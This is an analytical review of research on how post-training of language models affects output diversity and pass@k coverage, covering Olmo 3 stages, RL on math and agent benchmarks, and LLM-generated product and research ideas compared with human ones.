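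Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined the separate stages. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. The 13 models they tested, all with about 7 billion parameters, were:

- the base model
- three "Think" models, one after each stage of training to write out reasoning before answering
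- three "Instruct" models, one after each stage of training to answer directly
- six "RL-Zero" models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with different kinds of reward.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from each model, at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, on 15 tasks including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions on contested topics. They removed the Think models' written reasoning before comparing the answers. They measured semantic diversity mainly by the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

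| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | the only stage | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward and no KL penalty, narrowed the distribution the most. A model that perfectly minimizes its prediction loss on example answers reproduces the distribution of those answers, however narrow it is. The Think model was trained on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If the base model occasionally gave a kind of excellent answer that those two never give, fine-tuning will make it rarer.

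Fine-tuning can also increase variety. The Instruct lineage started from the Think model after its fine-tuning, rather than from the base model. Instruct's own fine-tuning, on answers from a wider range of sources, raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias toward collapse. It could raise or lower diversity toward that of the target data, depending on the model and dataset.

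Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data affects where diversity disappears. This is plausible, but they compared only two lineages from one model family, and the two differed in starting point and answer format as well as data. The order of the stages also matters. Preference training removed little diversity from the Think model, perhaps because little was left.

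GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis applies most directly to the preference stage, which used direct preference optimization. This method trains on ranked pairs without a separate reward model but has the same target p*. The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty (b = 0), so with unequal rewards the optimum would put all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs. In practice, this stage slightly increased diversity in one lineage and slightly reduced it in the other, so real runs can evidently end far from the optimum.

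The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity partly because they remained much like the base model. They solved 50% to 61% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Diversity also depended somewhat on the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

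Variety of wording is a poor guide to these changes. On story prompts, Think's stories became more similar in meaning, with semantic diversity falling from 0.54 to 0.20, even though its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning made the Think models' answers more alike. They report that suppressing it did not restore diversity on any task, but their detailed results do not fully support this. On three summarization tasks, the final Think model's semantic diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32, from 0.09 to 0.22 and from 0.09 to 0.17. The first two increases closed most of the gap to the base model. Quality fell sharply on at least one of these tasks, so much of the added variety may have come from bad summaries. On most other tasks diversity changed little, which suggests that the narrowing is mainly in the trained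 model and not in the answer format.

### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some diversity is lost only because wrong answers disappear, and best-of-N would have discarded those anyway. On six tasks with automatic checks, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. They treat the drop among correct answers as real narrowing and the rest of the drop as the removal of errors.

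For example, suppose diversity among all answers falls from 0.30 to 0.10, while diversity among correct answers falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The total fall is 0.20 and the fall among correct answers is 0.12, so 60% of the loss is real narrowing. The actual shares varied widely by task:

| Task | Share of lost diversity that was real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
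| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57% to 64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

So on HumanEval, almost all of the measured loss of variety came from wrong programs disappearing. This result may depend on the measure, because embeddings made for ordinary language can miss differences in how programs work. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs. Think's programs scored 0.53 for structural variety on HumanEval, while the base model's scored 0.89 on MBPP. The comparison is weak because the problem sets differ, but it suggests that variety in code narrowed more than the table shows.

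Another weakness of the split is that diversity among correct answers can be measured only on prompts where a model gives at least two correct answers, and the base model does so on fewer prompts than a trained model. If the two models' averages cover different prompts, part of the apparent narrowing could come from the difference in prompts.

Even so, the correct answers were very similar to one another. On GSM8K, about 8.5 of the base model's 16 answers were correct, and these were as varied as 1.7 completely different answers. The fully trained models got up to 15 right, but on most of the checked tasks their correct answers were only as varied as 1.3 to 1.6 completely different ones. If every correct answer is equally valuable, this lack of variety doesn't hurt a search on problems the model can already solve. It could hurt when some correct answers are much better than others, or when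 a harder problem needs a method that training has made rare.

In story writing, which has no correct answers to separate out, post-training reduced diversity but raised judged quality. The base model's 16 stories were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while the final Think and Instruct models' stories were as varied as about 2.6. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This result is consistent with an upward shift of the whole quality distribution, as in the normal case above, but doesn't prove one, because a model can win nearly all pairwise comparisons even if the base model's best story in 1,000 is better than its own.

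## Tests on tasks with checkable answers

When a program can check answers, researchers can test whether post-training makes a large search worse. They give a base model and its post-trained version the same number of attempts at each task, then compare coverage, the share of tasks that each model solves at least once. The post-trained model usually has much higher coverage with one attempt per task, but it can have lower coverage than the base model with 100.

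Suppose a base model solves each task in 5% of its attempts, while the trained model always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The trained model leads by 60% to 5% on the first attempt. The base model overtakes it after 18 attempts, and after 128 it has solved 99.9% of the tasks. The base model can overtake the trained one only if training lowered the success rate on at least some tasks.

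### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for reinforcement learning in which a program rewards correct answers. Most of their mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and versions of them that other developers had trained on the GSM8K and MATH problems. The researchers sampled up to 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The base and trained models had the same temperature (0.6), top-p (0.95) and prompt, which contained no worked examples.

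The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

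The curves were similar for programming and visual problems, but the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned. The tests therefore show how reinforcement learning changed a post-trained model, but they don't show how much that model already differed from its base model.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and held back another 821. The table shows one of these runs, which used the standard algorithm GRPO.

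| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On the held-out problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than 1 point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points, or about 36 problems. Stopping this run early would have kept most of the held-out gain in pass@1 and avoided much of the loss in pass@256.

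Some results from the same experiments fit poorly with the claim that base models consistently win at large k. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms. At 256 attempts, three of the six trained models solved 69.2% to 69.7% of the held-out problems, against 69.1% for the base model, and all six were slightly ahead of it on another test set, MATH500. Differences this small may be noise, but they suggest that moderate training does little damage to coverage.

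A KL penalty of strength 0.001 did not protect coverage either. Pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly, although that run stopped at 220 steps and had a lower pass@1.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model's distribution, because the base model gave the trained model's answers as high an average probability per token as its own most typical answers. However, this test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. An average over hundreds of tokens can also hide one very unlikely step that the solution depends on. The coverage results are stronger evidence because they measure how many problems the base model actually solved.

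### Base models as agents

One might expect agents to be different. An agent calls tools and reacts to the results over many turns, and pretraining text contains few examples of this, so post-training might have to teach the skill from scratch. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, published in October. They compared 14 pairs of open base and post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, with 3 to 35 billion parameters. Each model made 128 attempts at every task in three benchmarks:

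- BFCL has 200 tasks in which the model must call functions over several turns and leave the environment in the right final state.
- WebShop has 500 shopping requests. The model searches a simulated shop of 1,000 products, and it succeeds only if it buys one that fully matches the request.
- ACEBench has 770 tasks, but only 20 of them are multi-turn agent tasks. The others are mostly single requests to call the right tool.

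Post-training changed results most sharply for the largest Gemma model, gemma-4-31B. On WebShop, the post-trained version solved 26.0% of the tasks on all 128 attempts, while the base version solved none that consistently. But the base version solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once, compared with 56.0% for the post-trained version, and it took the lead after about three attempts.

The next table gives coverage at 128 attempts for the largest model in each family and for two of the smallest. Each cell gives the base model's figure first, then the post-trained model's.

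| Model | BFCL | WebShop | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.5% / 83.5% | 87.6% / 56.0% | 94.2% / 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0% / 64.0% | 83.8% / 61.8% | 94.4% / 87.9% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 87.0% / 86.5% | 84.4% / 74.6% | 95.1% / 94.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 59.0% / 65.0% | 78.8% / 73.0% | 93.9% / 93.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 27.0% / 38.5% | 48.6% / 65.2% | 85.6% / 89.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 24.0% / 61.5% | 32.6% / 68.8% | 85.7% / 85.8% |

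The base model had higher coverage in 26 of the 42 pairs of model and benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 31 pairs, with the base model ahead in 18 and the post-trained model in 13. Half of the base model's 18 clear leads were on WebShop. On BFCL, the base model was clearly ahead in only one of 14 pairs, and the post-trained model in nine.

Model size explains part of the pattern. On average across all four families and three benchmarks, the largest base models overtook their post-trained versions after about 22 attempts, while the smallest never did within 128. The small base models often could not produce a well-formed tool call, a problem that post-training fixed.

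The two versions also solve partly different tasks. On BFCL, the base version of Ministral 3 14B solved 59% of the tasks and the post-trained version solved 65%, but at least one of them solved 81%. In a large search, splitting the attempts between two generators can therefore solve more tasks than giving them all to the better one.

### What the Sharpening Tax measures

Oh and colleagues summarize each comparison in one number. For a budget of K attempts, they first calculate how much a model gains from retries:

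S(K) = average of (pass@K - pass@k) over k = 1, …, K-1, divided by (1 - pass@1)

The Sharpening Tax is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts it is positive in 36 of the 42 cases.

The tax can be positive even when post-training doesn't lower coverage. Suppose a base model's pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 are 20%, 35% and 50%, while the post-trained model's are 45%, 48% and 50%. On average, pass@1 and pass@2 are 22.5 points below pass@3 for the base model and 3.5 points below it for the post-trained model. Dividing these gaps by the first-attempt failure rates of 80% and 55% gives 0.28 and 0.06, and the tax is the difference, 0.22. Both models solve half the tasks in three attempts, but the post-trained model solves more tasks when allowed only one or two.

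Oh and colleagues explain this by proving that, before the division by 1 - pass@1, the sum of the gaps equals the expected number of failed attempts before a first success, counting only tasks that the model solves within the budget. A task contributes nothing if the model solves it on the first attempt or never. The measure therefore falls by the same amount whether training makes the model always solve or always fail a task that it used to solve occasionally.

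In 12 of the 36 cases with a positive tax, the post-trained model still had higher coverage at 128 attempts. On BFCL, for example, post-training raised Gemma 4 12B's coverage from 47% to 74%, with a tax of 0.075. On WebShop, it lowered Gemma 4 31B's coverage by 32 points, with a tax of only 0.036. The tax measures how much less a model benefits from retries, but comparing pass@K directly is a better way to choose which model to search with.

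### Interfaces, cutoffs and thinking mode

The base models used a special harness, a program that turns the conversation into plain text, adds instructions for requesting a tool, and converts the model's reply into a tool call. The harness includes no solved examples. The post-trained models used each benchmark's standard interface.

On BFCL, gemma-4-31B's base version solved no tasks in 32 attempts without the harness, but 86.5% with it. The post-trained version did worse with the harness, solving 21.5% of tasks compared with 83.0% with the standard interface. So when a model never solves a task, the obstacle may be the format of the conversation rather than the task itself.

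Giving each model the interface that suits it best is reasonable, since people would use the models that way. The main WebShop result also holds when both models use the harness. In 32 attempts, gemma-4-31B's base version solved 78.4% of the tasks and the post-trained version solved 54.4%. But without the harness, the post-trained version solved more, with 52.0% against the base version's 38.8%.

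At least one of the base models' clear wins seems to depend on the interface. On ACEBench, the post-trained Qwen2.5 32B solved 87.9% of the tasks in 128 attempts with the standard interface. With the harness, it solved 93.7% in 32 attempts, close to the base model's 94.4% in 128. Oh and colleagues chose the standard interface for post-trained models because those models did better with it on average, but this model did not on ACEBench.

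Their main comparison also turned off thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. They argue that thinking would give the post-trained models more computation per attempt. When they turned thinking on for two large models on BFCL, the post-trained models' accuracy and coverage improved, but the base models still caught up at large k. They did not report the same test for WebShop, where the base models' advantage was largest. This gap is important because many people use post-trained models with thinking on.

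The top-p cutoff of 0.95, which both Yue's and Oh's groups used in their main comparisons, may also contribute. Suppose training raises the probability of a model's most likely next token from 90% to 96%. The cutoff keeps at least one alternative at 90% but removes them all at 96%, so a modest change from training can rule out every output that needs a different token at that point. Without the cutoff, the post-trained models might solve some of the tasks they never solved in these tests.

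### Higher temperatures and an adaptive sampler

Oh and colleagues raised the temperature of the largest post-trained model in each family from the default (0.4 on BFCL, 0.7 on the other benchmarks) to 1.0 and 1.3. This usually improved coverage at larger numbers of attempts. It did not improve pass@1 on any of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and clearly lowered it on some. Raising the temperature had little effect on the post-trained gemma-4-31B, which had lost the most on WebShop. For Ministral 3 14B, a temperature of 1.0 gave better pass@32 than 1.3 on two benchmarks.

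They conclude that no single temperature resolves the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. But a search that needs only one success can accept a lower pass@1. In a test more relevant to such a search, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs had the same entropy as the base model's, which on one benchmark meant going from 0.6 to 0.9. The trained model's coverage rose slightly but stayed below the base model's.

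Oh and colleagues' own remedy, posterior-tempered group sampling (PTGS), changes the temperature during training, separately for each task:

1. Keep a running count of successes and failures on the task, with older results counting for less.
2. Draw an estimate of the current success rate from the range of rates that these counts make plausible.
3. Compare the estimate with a target rate, which in most runs rises from 25% to 50% during training.
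4. Sample the next group of attempts at a higher temperature if the estimate is below the target, and at a lower one if it is above.
5. Update the model as usual.

With the setting used for the PPO algorithm, the temperature falls from 1.5 for a task the model always fails to 1 for a task it solves at the target rate, and to 0.67 for a task it always solves. The aim is to produce rare successes on hard tasks so that training can reinforce them.

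The tests of the sampler used two small puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model. The table gives averages over five training runs, on 64 new tasks with 128 attempts per task and no cutoff.

| Training | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@128 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
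| PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| PPO with PTGS | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| GRPO | 36.5% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 77.8% |
| GRPO with PTGS | 39.1% | 72.5% | 67.3% | 81.2% |

Ordinary training reduced coverage by 11 to 22 points here, so a cutoff cannot be the only cause of such losses. PTGS recovered about 30% to 80% of the lost coverage and raised pass@1, but no version matched the untrained model at 128 attempts.

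Part of the gain may come simply from a higher sampling temperature. On Sokoban, PPO at a fixed training temperature of 1.5 reached 64.4% coverage, compared with 69.7% for PTGS, and the confidence intervals overlap. But on FrozenLake, the same temperature lowered coverage to 68.4%. The adaptive sampler looks promising, but the evidence comes from one small model and two simple games.

### When training raises coverage

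Learning from a stronger model can raise coverage even at large k. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The trained version had much higher coverage at every k they tested. In the Olmo 3 results, fine-tuning on other models' reasoning removed most of the variety in the answers, but a model can lose variety overall and still solve more problems if the examples teach it methods that it rarely or never produced before.

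Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of teaching with reinforcement learning in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They start from a weakness in GRPO, which scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below its group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards equal the average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, all eight attempts in a group of eight will fail 97% of the time.

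Each round of their method has three steps. They first make three sets of 256 attempts at every training problem to measure how hard each problem is for the current model. They then choose 20 problems, half barely within the model's reach and half just beyond it, and fine-tune the model on a teacher's worked solutions. Finally, they run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models therefore solved problems that their starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

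This shows that a training process can expand coverage, but not that reinforcement learning alone did so, because the teacher's solutions added information. The result also depends on few problems. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 problems each, and the third benchmark, MATH500, leaves little room for improvement at 256 attempts. If the three benchmarks count equally, solving about nine more AIME problems could account for the average gain. Most of the five starting models had already been post-trained, so "beyond the base model" here mostly means beyond the starting model.

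Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can expand coverage without a teacher. *ProRL* (2025) argues that training for much longer than usual lets a model solve problems its starting model could not. AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, a reasoning model from Nvidia, still outperformed its starting model at 128 attempts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that the trained models outperformed their starting models on logic puzzles even with many attempts. The paper suggests that pretraining text includes little material of this kind, so reinforcement learning has to teach a new skill instead of favoring an existing one.

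These findings conflict less with the crossing curves than they seem to, because training lowers the success rate on some tasks and raises it on others, and coverage depends on which effect is larger. A small Gemma model that cannot write a tool call solves few tasks to begin with, so training can add many and take away few. There is less room for gains and more for losses in a Qwen model that already solves two-thirds of a set of competition problems within 256 attempts. Long training can also either raise or lower coverage. In Yue and colleagues' run, more steps on the same 2,000 problems lowered it, so the range of problems and the sampling method probably matter more than the number of steps.

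### Lucky answers

All these comparisons count any accepted answer as a success, even though bad reasoning can produce one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would find the right answer to a given problem with probability 1 - 0.999^1024, or 64%, in 1,024 attempts. On a yes-or-no question, its chance would be 99.9% in ten attempts. When the range of possible answers is narrow, every model's coverage approaches 100% and no longer reflects real differences between models.

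Base models probably also benefit more from lucky guesses. A base model that gives 100 different answers has many chances to hit the right one by accident, while a post-trained model that gives the same wrong answer 128 times has none.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading the accepted solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck therefore doesn't seem to explain the base models' advantage, though the AIME sample is tiny. Wen and colleagues (2026) take a more favorable view of reinforcement learning and use measures that require correct reasoning as well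 as a correct answer.

Oh and colleagues chose agent tasks partly because a model cannot get credit on them by reaching the right final answer by luck. This reason is less convincing for WebShop, which checks only what the model buys. A model that buys a different product on each attempt may eventually buy the right one without understanding the request. That could explain part of the base models' large advantage on this benchmark.

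### What success and failure leave out

Pass@k depends only on the success rate for each task. Suppose two models each solve a problem in 10% of their attempts, one always by the same method and the other by 20 different methods. They have the same pass@k at every k. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reports changes in diversity that pass@k does not detect for similar reasons. An unchanged pass@k is therefore weak evidence that post-training has preserved a model's range of ideas.

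A pass-or-fail check doesn't measure how good an accepted answer is. If a checker accepts two proofs, pass@k counts them equally, even if one is routine and the other introduces a method that solves ten further problems. These tests can therefore show that a model has stopped producing any acceptable answer to a task, but not whether its best acceptable answers have become better or worse. WebShop gives partial credit for products that match some of a request, but Oh and colleagues counted only full matches.

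None of these studies compares a closed frontier model with its own base model, which developers seldom release. The evidence that larger base models tend to overtake sooner comes from models with at most 35 billion parameters. This pattern may not hold for frontier models, whose developers can spend far more on reinforcement learning and train on a much wider range of tasks.

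## Tests on open-ended tasks with graded quality

Product ideas, stories and research proposals have no correct answer for a program to check, but people can rate their quality. With enough ratings, researchers can test whether a generator with less varied outputs also has a lower-rated best output.

### Ideas as draws from a parent distribution

Innovation researchers modeled this kind of search long before language models. Terwiesch and colleagues trace the model to Dahan and Mendelson (2001) and Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010). In this model, a company draws ideas from an underlying distribution and keeps only the best one. It can get a better top idea by generating more ideas, raising their average quality, or increasing the variance in their quality.

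Suppose a company has 200 ideas whose ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 points on a 100-point scale. Making every idea one point better raises the expected rating of the best idea by one point. Adding one point to the standard deviation raises it by about 2.7 points, and so does doubling the number of ideas to 400.

A language model can generate many ideas for almost nothing, whereas Terwiesch and colleagues put the usual cost of an idea in a company at tens to hundreds of dollars, including meetings and travel. They worry about variety, because a model that keeps returning to the same few themes may miss the best ideas. Ratings can test this concern because it is about the quality of the ideas as well as their content.

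### The product ideas in detail

Terwiesch and colleagues compared GPT-4's product ideas with students'. Raters judged how likely they were to buy each product on a five-point scale from "definitely would not" to "definitely would". The researchers converted the answers to purchase probabilities of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and averaged them for each idea. A separate panel rated how novel each idea was compared with other products they had seen.

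| | Students | GPT-4, no examples in prompt | GPT-4, six examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas in the overall top 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity within the pool | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

The last row gives the average cosine similarity between the ideas' embeddings, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. GPT-4's ideas were nearly twice as similar to each other as the students' were. Most of this difference is in what the products do, since 80% to 90% of it remained after a model rewrote all 400 ideas in one style.

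We can work out how the ratings were spread from Terwiesch and colleagues' regression results:

| Percentile of purchase intent | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 25% | 33% |
| 50th | 42% | 47% |
| 80th | 49% | 60% |
| 90th | 55% | 63% |

Both groups span about 30 points from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so at this sample size, the loss of variety did not shorten the upper tail of rated quality.

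Terwiesch and colleagues say in their main text that GPT-4's advantage was especially strong among the best ideas, but a supplementary analysis describes it as closer to a broad upward shift. A broad shift fits the numbers better. If both groups were normally distributed with this spread and GPT-4's average were 7.5 points higher, GPT-4 would have about 31 of the top 40 ideas. It had 35, and chance could explain the difference.

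The ratings are also noisy. In the test of whether GPT-4's writing style explained its advantage, different people rated the original and reworded versions of each student idea, and the two scores correlated at only 0.53. If rewording left an idea's quality unchanged, about half of the variation in scores came from who rated it. This noise makes the spread in quality look more similar between the students' ideas and GPT-4's than it is. For example, if the true standard deviation of GPT-4's ideas were 22% smaller than the students', it would look only about 11% smaller in the ratings.

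Absolute purchase-intent scores are even less dependable. The same 200 student ideas averaged 40.4% with the first panel and 55.6% with the panel that also saw the reworded versions. That 15-point difference is larger than GPT-4's lead, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing ideas within one panel.

### What purchase intent can miss

Raters may be willing to buy a product that isn't new, such as a desk lamp, so Terwiesch and colleagues split all 400 ideas at the median of each rating to see which were both appealing and new.

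| Purchase intent | Novelty | Students' ideas | GPT-4's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 48 | 48 |
| High | Low | 30 | 74 |
| Low | High | 69 | 34 |
| Low | Low | 53 | 44 |

GPT-4's lead comes entirely from appealing but familiar products. If an idea has to be both appealing and new to be worth much, GPT-4 had no advantage on this count. (The median is a low bar, however, and the table does not show whose best idea was better among the 48.)

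The products that GPT-4 missed were mostly unusual ones that people did not want. Purchase intent fell by about 2.9 points on average for every 0.1 of embedding distance between a student's idea and the nearest GPT-4 idea. But distance explained only 8% of the variation in purchase intent, so a few of the distant ideas could still have been excellent.

Terwiesch and colleagues defend their use of purchase intent by citing Kornish and Ulrich (2014), who found that the average intent of target customers was the best indicator of an idea's future value. This is a good reason to use the measure for ordinary products, but it is less helpful for breakthroughs. The maximum score of 100% is only about twice GPT-4's average, while a very successful product can earn thousands of times as much as a typical one.

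The sample is also far too small to show differences in rare ideas. Suppose one student idea in 1,000 is a breakthrough of a kind that GPT-4 never produces. A sample of 200 student ideas would have an 82% chance of including none, and the comparison would then look the same as it does now. A search with a million draws depends on ideas a thousand times rarer than these breakthroughs.

Other tasks may give different results. Terwiesch and colleagues also cite Koivisto and Grassini (2023), who asked people and chatbots for creative uses of everyday objects. The chatbots did better than the average person, but the best human ideas matched or exceeded the chatbots' ideas.

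### Attempts to restore variety

Terwiesch and colleagues also tested newer models, different prompts and a mixture of models. They measured the variety of the ideas but not their quality. The table gives one minus the average similarity for 100 ideas from each source.

| Source | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four models pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random student personas | 0.757 |
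| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, standard prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, standard prompt | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o asked twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
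| o3-mini | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

The last row is the most relevant to best-of-N, which draws each output independently. In the standard setup, a model writes many ideas in one session and can avoid repeating itself. GPT-4o's ideas were much less varied when each came from a new session, so a search that samples one idea at a time will probably produce much more repetition than is usually reported.

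Newer models usually produced more varied ideas than GPT-4, but o3-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, produced less varied ones and kept proposing desk organizers. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of the ideas shared the same features, such as added scents.

Ideas pooled from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 came close to the students' ideas, with no statistically significant difference. But the pool scored only 0.007 higher than GPT-4 Turbo alone. Pooling is probably most useful to someone who doesn't know which model's ideas vary most.

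Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 increased diversity from 0.618 to 0.679. Terwiesch and colleagues report that the output often became nonsensical above 1, so raising the temperature is a less effective way to increase diversity than a good prompt.

Personas increased variety most when they were varied but still relevant. Prompts that described 20 quite different students gave more variety than prompts that described 20 similar business students or outlandish personas such as a Mars colonist. This result may not carry over to other tasks. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalyzed data from Boussioux and colleagues (2024), who asked GPT-4 for business problems and solutions related to recycling and reuse, and found that random personas made the ideas more alike. In one comparison, average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560.

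*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) had earlier tested 35 prompts on the same product task with GPT-4. Telling the model to think like Steve Jobs reduced the average similarity between ideas only from 0.377 to 0.368, and giving it a *Harvard Business Review* article on brainstorming raised it to 0.387. The model produced the most varied ideas when told to list short ideas, make them bolder and more different, and then write the descriptions.

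They also estimated how many distinct ideas each prompt could produce from how often ideas repeated, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from how often they recatch marked fish. The estimates were about 3,700 for the basic prompt and 4,700 for the step-by-step one. These are probably too low if some ideas are far more likely than others, because a limited sample contains mostly the common ones.

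### More ideas and better coverage

Terwiesch and colleagues also tested whether generating more ideas with GPT-4o would eventually cover the same range as the students' ideas. They measured the embedding distance from each of the 200 student ideas to the nearest GPT-4o idea.

| GPT-4o ideas | Average distance to nearest | Distance for the hardest student idea to match |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.546 | 0.762 |
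| 1,000 | 0.478 | 0.711 |

They say that coverage was still improving at 1,000 ideas and had almost reached human level. The second claim seems too strong. Meincke and colleagues counted two product ideas as identical only if the distance between them was 0.2 or less, so a typical student idea was still far from having a match. If each further tenfold increase in the number of ideas lowered the average distance by another 0.068, reaching 0.2 would take more than ten million ideas.

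Better coverage helps find the single best idea only if the regions GPT-4o rarely reaches contain a better idea than the ones it already finds. Nobody rated the 1,000 ideas, so the experiment cannot show whether those regions contain one.

### Distinct outputs above a quality threshold

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* measures quality and variety together, and its programming test needs no human raters. Each of 108 prompts describes the input to a program but does not specify what the program should do. A program counts as valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test input. Two valid programs count as different if their outputs differ on at least one test input.

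Over 32 attempts per prompt, the preference-trained models produced more distinct valid programs than models trained only to imitate examples, because more of their programs ran. Among the valid programs, the preference-trained models had more duplicates.

This lead might not last in a larger search. Suppose one model writes valid programs 87.5% of the time, spread evenly over 15 kinds, and another writes them only 30% of the time, spread evenly over 100 kinds. In 32 attempts, the first model finds about 13 kinds and the second about 9. In 320 attempts, the first finds all 15 and the second about 62. These figures are invented, but they show why a test with 32 samples can't establish which model is better for a search with thousands.

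A program that runs without errors is also not necessarily good. In the creative writing test, where a language model graded the stories, preference-trained models again did better on the combined measure, but neither test compared the models' best outputs.

### Thousands of research ideas

In a larger search, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. The prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. Even so, only about 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, were distinct, and the number of distinct ideas leveled off as the model generated more.

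If quality is normally distributed and unrelated to how often an idea appears, the best of 200 distinct ideas is about 2.75 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.6 for the best of 4,000. The real loss from duplicates may be smaller, because Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to an earlier idea was above 0.8, and two such ideas could still differ in a detail that makes one of them work. The number of distinct ideas also depends on the task. Meincke and colleagues used the same threshold for product ideas, with a different embedding, and estimated thousands of distinct ones.

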